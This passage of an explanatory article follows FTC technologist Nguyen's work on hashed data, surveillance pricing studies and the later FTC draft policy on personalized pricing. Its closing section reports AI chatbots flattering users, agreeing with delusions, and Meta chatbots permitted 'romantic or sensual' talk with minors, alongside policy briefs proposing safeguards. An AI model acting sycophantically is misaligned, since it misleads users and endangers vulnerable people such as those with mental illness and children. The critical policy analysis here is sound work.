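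Companies can try to avoid these limits by claiming that their data is anonymous, often because they have hashed it. Felten had warned that companies can match records hashed in the same way. They can sometimes also recover the original data. For example, a pharmacy might hash a customer's phone number and send the result to an advertising company with a note of what the customer bought. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within minutes. The advertising company can then find the hash that matches the pharmacy's and see which number produced it. After the staff warning of July 2024, a company that still called hashed data anonymous would risk a deception case, although the warning did not create a new rule.

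### Surveillance pricing

Nguyen published her most detailed writing on personal data at the end of her tenure, in an FTC post of 17 January 2025 about surveillance pricing, the practice of using personal data to set individual prices. PYMNTS's *FTC Urges Continued Research Into ‘Surveillance Pricing’* attributes the post to Nguyen and Levine. They compared modern data brokers to the mailing list companies of the 1940s, which rented out the names of left-handed golfers. People could throw away a catalogue, they wrote, but companies now record "every click, every mouse move". They feared that businesses would abandon the custom of charging everyone the same price.

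Sellers have long based some prices partly on who was buying, as an FTC (2024) staff post acknowledged. To find out what technology had changed, the commission sent 6(b) orders in July 2024 to eight intermediaries, companies that supply pricing tools or advice to retailers and other businesses. The orders asked what the intermediaries sold, where the data came from, who used the products and for what, and how the products affected consumers and prices, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. Staff published early findings in the FTC (2025) research summaries, drawing on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The commissioners voted 3-2 to release the findings.

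Pricing based on tracking begins on a website or in an app, where cookies (small files stored in a browser) and similar tools can record what shoppers click, how far they scroll, and whether they leave with items still in the basket. A retailer can add its own purchase records and data from brokers, and link everything to the email address a shopper enters at checkout. Software then sorts shoppers into groups or estimates how much a higher price would deter them. For example, it may rate someone who sorts products by lowest price as more price-sensitive than someone who pays for fast delivery. The retailer uses the results to set a price, offer or withhold a discount, or decide which products to show first, and the shopper's response becomes data for the next decision.

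Some pricing tools set prices for a group of stores using total sales and competitors' prices, without any information about individual customers. Some of the intermediaries objected to the suggestion that their products set individual prices.

In the staff's best-known example, a shop's software identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results. The parent does not pay more than anyone else for the same thermometer, but may buy a more expensive one because the cheaper ones are harder to find. Other examples include a hesitant gambler who sees a pop-up of popular matches and a flood victim who gets advertisements for stress-relief supplements. All the use cases were hypothetical, as the law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). Staff based them on what the tools could do, and did not report that any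 shop had treated new parents this way.

Other findings rest on company documents. The intermediaries had at least 250 clients, including grocery, clothing and hardware stores. Several said their tools supported revenue growth of 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed increases in profit margins of 1 to 4 percent. The client count shows that the market exists, but not how many businesses charged individual prices, because it covers every kind of tool in the study. The revenue and margin figures are the intermediaries' claims about their own products. Even if accurate, they do not show that prices rose, because margins can also rise when costs fall, and staff had not yet measured the effect on prices. The published version blacks out the references to the documents, so outsiders cannot check how well the documents support each statement.

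Economists have a standard argument that personalised prices can lower what some buyers pay. Suppose a thermometer costs a shop $8, one parent would pay up to $20 for it, and another would pay up to $12. If the shop must choose a single price, it makes the most by charging $20, for a profit of $12 on one sale, and the second parent goes without. Charging $12 would bring two sales but a total profit of only $8. A shop that can tell the parents apart will also sell to the second one for $12, and the first is no worse off.

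The result changes if the second parent would pay $16, because the best single price is then $16 and both parents buy. With personalised prices, the first parent pays $20, the second still pays $16, and only the shop gains. So whether the argument holds in a given market depends on what buyers would pay and whether they can go elsewhere. In one example from the research summaries, a pharmacy could send discount codes to people who rarely buy a product and leave out its regular customers, who would probably buy it anyway.

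Nguyen and Levine did not discuss the possible gains for buyers with less to spend. They argued that the danger was greatest when a shopper could not see how a seller had set the price or could not easily find another seller with a standard price. They gave the example of cars, whose buyers often learn the true cost only after a long negotiation. Under the FTC's policy on unfairness, a seller breaks the law by unreasonably creating or exploiting an obstacle to consumers' free choice. They suggested that a false countdown that stops a shopper from comparing a personalised "discount" with other offers could therefore be illegal, even if the personalised price is not.

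## How did Nguyen leave, and what became of the work?

On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration, the FTC published its AI partnerships report and its early findings on surveillance pricing. Nguyen and Levine posted their piece on pricing the same day, and Nguyen also posted a summary of the agency's technology work since June 2021. MLex's *US FTC technology office highlights key enforcement actions, remedies* (2025) still identified her as chief technologist, but someone else had the job by February.

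Nguyen's summary post on the FTC blog reads like a farewell, though it doesn't mention her leaving. In it she called the office's work "an indelible part of the agency" and thanked colleagues "as adaptable and resourceful as raccoons". Her FTC biography, now headed "Former Chief Technologist", gives neither a last day nor a reason for her departure. It is unclear whether she resigned or the new leadership replaced her.

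### The argument over early findings

The Republican commissioners were already objecting to the pace of work. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, on 16 January, Holyoak (2025) counted more than thirty matters the commission had voted on since the start of the year. She called it "wholly improper" for a "lame-duck Commission" to hurry out cases, guidance and interim findings when Khan should have been preparing an orderly transition, and warned that the next commission would have to spend scarce resources defending the results.

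The next day all five commissioners voted to publish the FTC partnerships report, though Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from its section on risks. They split 3-2 on the pricing findings, which came out the same day, so timing alone can't explain the difference. Staff had finished the partnerships study, but the pricing study was less than six months old and companies were still sending in documents.

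Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, based his objection on this. He wrote that interim reports from 6(b) studies were unusual and that research summaries of this kind were "unprecedented". He argued that later documents could make staff's first impressions out of date, and that using hypothetical examples in place of firm findings might weaken trust in the agency's studies. Companies might also cooperate less, he argued, if they feared that the agency would publish damaging material before they had finished answering. He accused the majority of rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline".

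In the FTC summaries, staff said they released the findings early because the market was moving fast and they wanted outside researchers to respond. They compared the summaries to preprints, draft chapters and beta versions of software. They also cited the office's original mandate to highlight market trends and, as a precedent, the agency's July 2024 interim report on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits.

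Ferguson replied that other fields were a poor guide for an agency that can force companies to hand over information. The comparison with preprints is also weak because other researchers can often check a preprint against its data, whereas the FTC had blacked out the references to company documents. Ferguson's worry about cooperation is less persuasive, since companies are legally required to answer a 6(b) order, although they can do so slowly or grudgingly. Staff had also been open about the limits of their work, naming the six companies whose documents they had used, warning that the findings could go out of date, and stating that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

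Later events strengthened the case for publishing the preliminary findings in January 2025. Ferguson had written that the public would value the study once it was complete. But in August 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026), an Associated Press report on the agency's next step, still cited the preliminary findings. If the majority had waited for a final report, the public might have learned nothing from the study.

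### The FTC under Ferguson

Ferguson became chairman on 20 January. Alongside the pricing findings, the FTC had invited public comments until 17 April. Ferguson closed the request less than a week after it opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). His dissent does not explain the decision, because he had complained that staff published before gathering enough evidence, and public comments would have given them more.

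Novak (2026) wrote in *Trump’s FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing ‘Personalized Pricing’*, on the technology site Gizmodo, that the Trump administration "killed" the whole study in 2025. Novak cites no order or date, so the early end to public comment is better established.

In February Jake Denton announced on X that he was joining the FTC, where he took over Nguyen's job as chief technology officer. Jody Godoy of Reuters reported that Denton had graduated from American University in 2021 and worked on technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In 2023 he had said that Congress should pass AI legislation, and he later co-wrote an article urging the United States to take a larger part in setting international AI standards.

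Outsiders can't easily tell what has happened to the Office of Technology since then. In August 2026, the 20 newest posts on the FTC technology blog dated from March 2024 to January 2025, with Nguyen's summary still at the top, so the office has stopped explaining its work there. Its technologists may still be working on cases, most of which were confidential under Nguyen too.

At least one post about AI has disappeared from the blog's list. In July 2024, staff wrote about the benefits and pitfalls of open-weights models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The FTC (2025) record of its technology work links to the post, but the August 2026 list omits it while keeping others from that summer. The omission does not show who removed the post, why, or whether a copy remains elsewhere on the site.

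The new leadership left some material from Khan's time online. The blog still listed the quote books from the AI summit and the posts on pricing. In July 2026, about eighteen months after Ferguson had stopped accepting comments, an FTC page still described a "shadowy ecosystem of surveillance pricing" and invited comments by 17 April 2025.

### Disclosure or a ban

On 19 August 2026 the FTC returned to the subject with a draft enforcement policy statement on what it now called personalized pricing. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on it for 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*. A policy statement tells companies how the commissioners interpret Section 5 and what cases they intend to bring, but it is not a rule, and the agency would still have to prove each violation.

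Under the FTC commissioners' draft, if people reasonably expect that a price will not depend on their personal data, a business that personalises it should clearly disclose that fact, the basis for it, and the types of data used. A business that failed to do so would probably be acting unfairly or deceptively. The commissioners acknowledged a few exceptions, such as insurance, where people already expect personal facts to affect the price.

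This was less of a turnaround for Ferguson than it may seem. When he voted for the study in July 2024, he wrote that consumers might see personalized pricing as "unfair or even manipulative", according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Novak argues that the FTC's term makes the practice sound milder, and notes that CBS News, PBS and even Consumer Reports used it after the August announcement. Novak may be right about the term's effect, but Ferguson had already used it in his January 2025 dissent.

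According to PYMNTS, lawyers at BCLP noticed that the draft does not mention the FTC's earlier work on pricing, including the staff reports. Nguyen's study and the draft have no documented link beyond their common subject.

Suppose a shop usually sells a thermometer for $12, but shows a price of $14 to a parent whose browsing suggests they are in a hurry. Under the draft, the shop should disclose that it personalised the price, that it did so by estimating what the parent would pay, and that it used browsing history. The parent could then look elsewhere, but would not necessarily learn that other people pay $12. Consumer Reports objected in a statement to Gizmodo that shoppers also need to know whether their price is above or below the original or average price.

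The draft may also not cover steering, as in the staff's example of the new parent and the baby thermometers. In that example, the shop personalises the order of search results but not the prices, so a duty to disclose personalised prices would not clearly apply.

Consumer Reports argued that shoppers should not have to read a detailed disclosure for every item to avoid paying more, and called on the FTC, Congress and the states to ban companies from using individual data to personalise prices. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, instead recommended limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving consumers more control over how companies use it. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) announced a joint comment to the FTC from several consumer advocates.

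EPIC pointed out that disclosure can help people decide whether to buy from a company, find out who has their data, and test whether prices break fairness laws. Without it, they may not know which prices to compare. A ban would spare shoppers that work. But unless legislators made an exception, it would also stop the personalised discounts that can make a product affordable for someone with less to spend.

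The commissioners wrote that Congress had not given them the power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. A complete ban would therefore have to come from Congress or the states, some of which have begun to pass their own laws. The commissioners declined to take a position on whether some practices could be unfair even when a company fully discloses them, and InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* concluded that disclosure was "not a safe harbor". The FTC could therefore still bring the kind of case that Nguyen and Levine had suggested over false countdowns.

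Industry groups thought the draft went too far. Advertising associations told the FTC that the draft would "create confusion and uncertainty", according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). InfoLawGroup said it would be difficult in practice because the data behind a price may vary by product and perhaps by person, and a shop would have to explain it at the point of sale without alarming the customer.

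NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026), NetChoice argued that the agency lacked evidence of a "widespread problem". A finished pricing study might have settled whether the problem was widespread.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food delivery firms to provide information for an inquiry into personalized pricing and compensation. Unlike the intermediaries in the 2024 study, these companies charge customers directly and should know how much each customer paid. The announcement lists the consumer protection bureau and the Office of Policy Planning but not the Office of Technology, though technologists could still be helping.

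### From targeted ads to targeted prices

Nguyen continued to work on pricing after leaving. In July 2025 she gave a keynote at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium in Washington, which she adapted into two essays for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. The same month, Georgetown Law (2025) announced that she and Erie Meyer were joining its technology institute as senior fellows, under a programme for former federal officials. Nguyen was also a senior fellow at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, but Vanderbilt now lists her as a former fellow in its biography of her.

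In the first essay, *The Price of Surveillance*, Nguyen divides the past century into four phases. Advertisers first aimed at broad groups through catalogues, radio and television. From the 1980s, computers and then the web let companies track individual customers, and social media and smartphones later added data on location and minute-by-minute behaviour. Since 2020, companies have used AI to infer more from this data, such as a person's mood or how much they might pay. Nguyen mainly argues that the cookies, pixels and other tools built to target advertisements can also be used to set prices.

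The evidence for this claim is stronger on what the tools can do than on what sellers charge. In one of Nguyen's examples, shoppers in the early 2000s found that Amazon was selling the same DVD at different prices. Amazon said it was varying prices at random to see how sales responded, and denied using demographics. If so, Amazon was experimenting on customers but wasn't using their data to set the prices.

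A 2014 study at Northeastern University provides more direct evidence. Researchers examined the accounts and cookies of more than 300 people on 16 shopping and travel sites, and found price discrimination and tests that steered some users towards more expensive hotels. Nguyen also cites Dana Calacci of Penn State, who collected data from 45 drivers on 76,000 rides and found that ride-sharing platforms kept 20 to 30 percent of each fare. This shows how little drivers are told about their pay, but a deduction of that size does not by itself mean that a platform personalises it.

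The second essay, *The Next Frontier of Surveillance*, sets out how to investigate pricing systems. Nguyen would begin with harm to people, then examine the infrastructure that made it possible, and then study particular pricing methods. Most of her examples for the first two steps are FTC cases. In one, the agency alleged that Avast's antivirus software had collected people's browsing histories and that a subsidiary had sold them to more than 100 other companies. The FTC's order banned Avast from selling browsing data for advertising, so it addressed the supply of data and not just one misuse of it.

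The pricing cases in the third step are more mixed, covering rent-setting software, invented "original" prices and shelf prices that did not match the price at checkout. None of these practices requires data about the individual buyer, so the cases are more useful as lessons in how to investigate prices than as evidence of surveillance pricing.

Nguyen also discusses websites that track prices on Amazon, where the price of popular Apple earphones can change by $40 or more. These sites can show that a price has changed but not why. They also follow a product over time, whereas an investigator looking for personalised prices needs to compare what different people see at the same moment. The Northeastern researchers' comparison of accounts and the car insurance study at Consumer Reports are better models.

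Nguyen ended by warning that regulators had acted on commercial surveillance "too late", after companies had built the infrastructure, and should not repeat the mistake with pricing. She also worried that shoppers with time and technical skill would learn to find fair prices while others paid more. Consumer Reports later made a similar objection to relying on disclosure.

### Chatbots that flatter

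In 2025 Nguyen, Meyer and Levine also wrote a series of briefs on AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy is especially dangerous for people with mental health problems, because a chatbot may agree with a delusion.

On 3 November, Georgetown Law (2025) published a brief responding to OpenAI's report on how often users showed signs of problems such as psychosis and self-harm, and how often its model's replies met the company's own standard. The brief's three writers asked why OpenAI had left out problems such as substance abuse, how it had identified the conversations, and how independent its medical advisers were. OpenAI had also warned that future figures might not be comparable with these. That is a serious weakness, because outsiders need comparable figures to tell whether the harm is declining.

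They proposed 17 measures. A company that could not stop dangerous sycophancy should recall the product entirely. Companies should stop making money from minors' data, including by training AI on it, and should keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The brief also called for independent audits, safety results published before each release, direct notice to users who had received harmful replies, and named executives responsible for the problem.

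Nguyen and her co-authors doubted that companies would adopt measures that might cost them revenue, so they also wrote for policymakers and enforcers. Their accompanying questions resemble the ones FTC technologists helped draft for investigations. For example, they asked what share of training data rewards agreement or flattery, and how often in the past year a safety review had overridden a commercial goal. They also asked companies what thresholds they used for recalls, but did not say how dangerous or frequent the replies would have to be to justify one, which an enforcer would need to know before ordering a recall.

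After Reuters found that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, listed stronger options that lawmakers and enforcers might consider to protect children. These included a ban on chatbots for children, a legal duty of care towards minors, protection for whistleblowers, and access for outside researchers, with safeguards for users' privacy.

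In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies for safeguards that overlapped with these proposals, including independent audits and notices to users exposed to harmful replies. State enforcers were already active on the issue, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety before the November brief appeared, so the overlap doesn't show that the briefs influenced the request. Nguyen is now a senior fellow at Columbia's Center for Law and the Economy, where she helps state and local agencies build the capacity to detect and investigate harm to consumers and competition.
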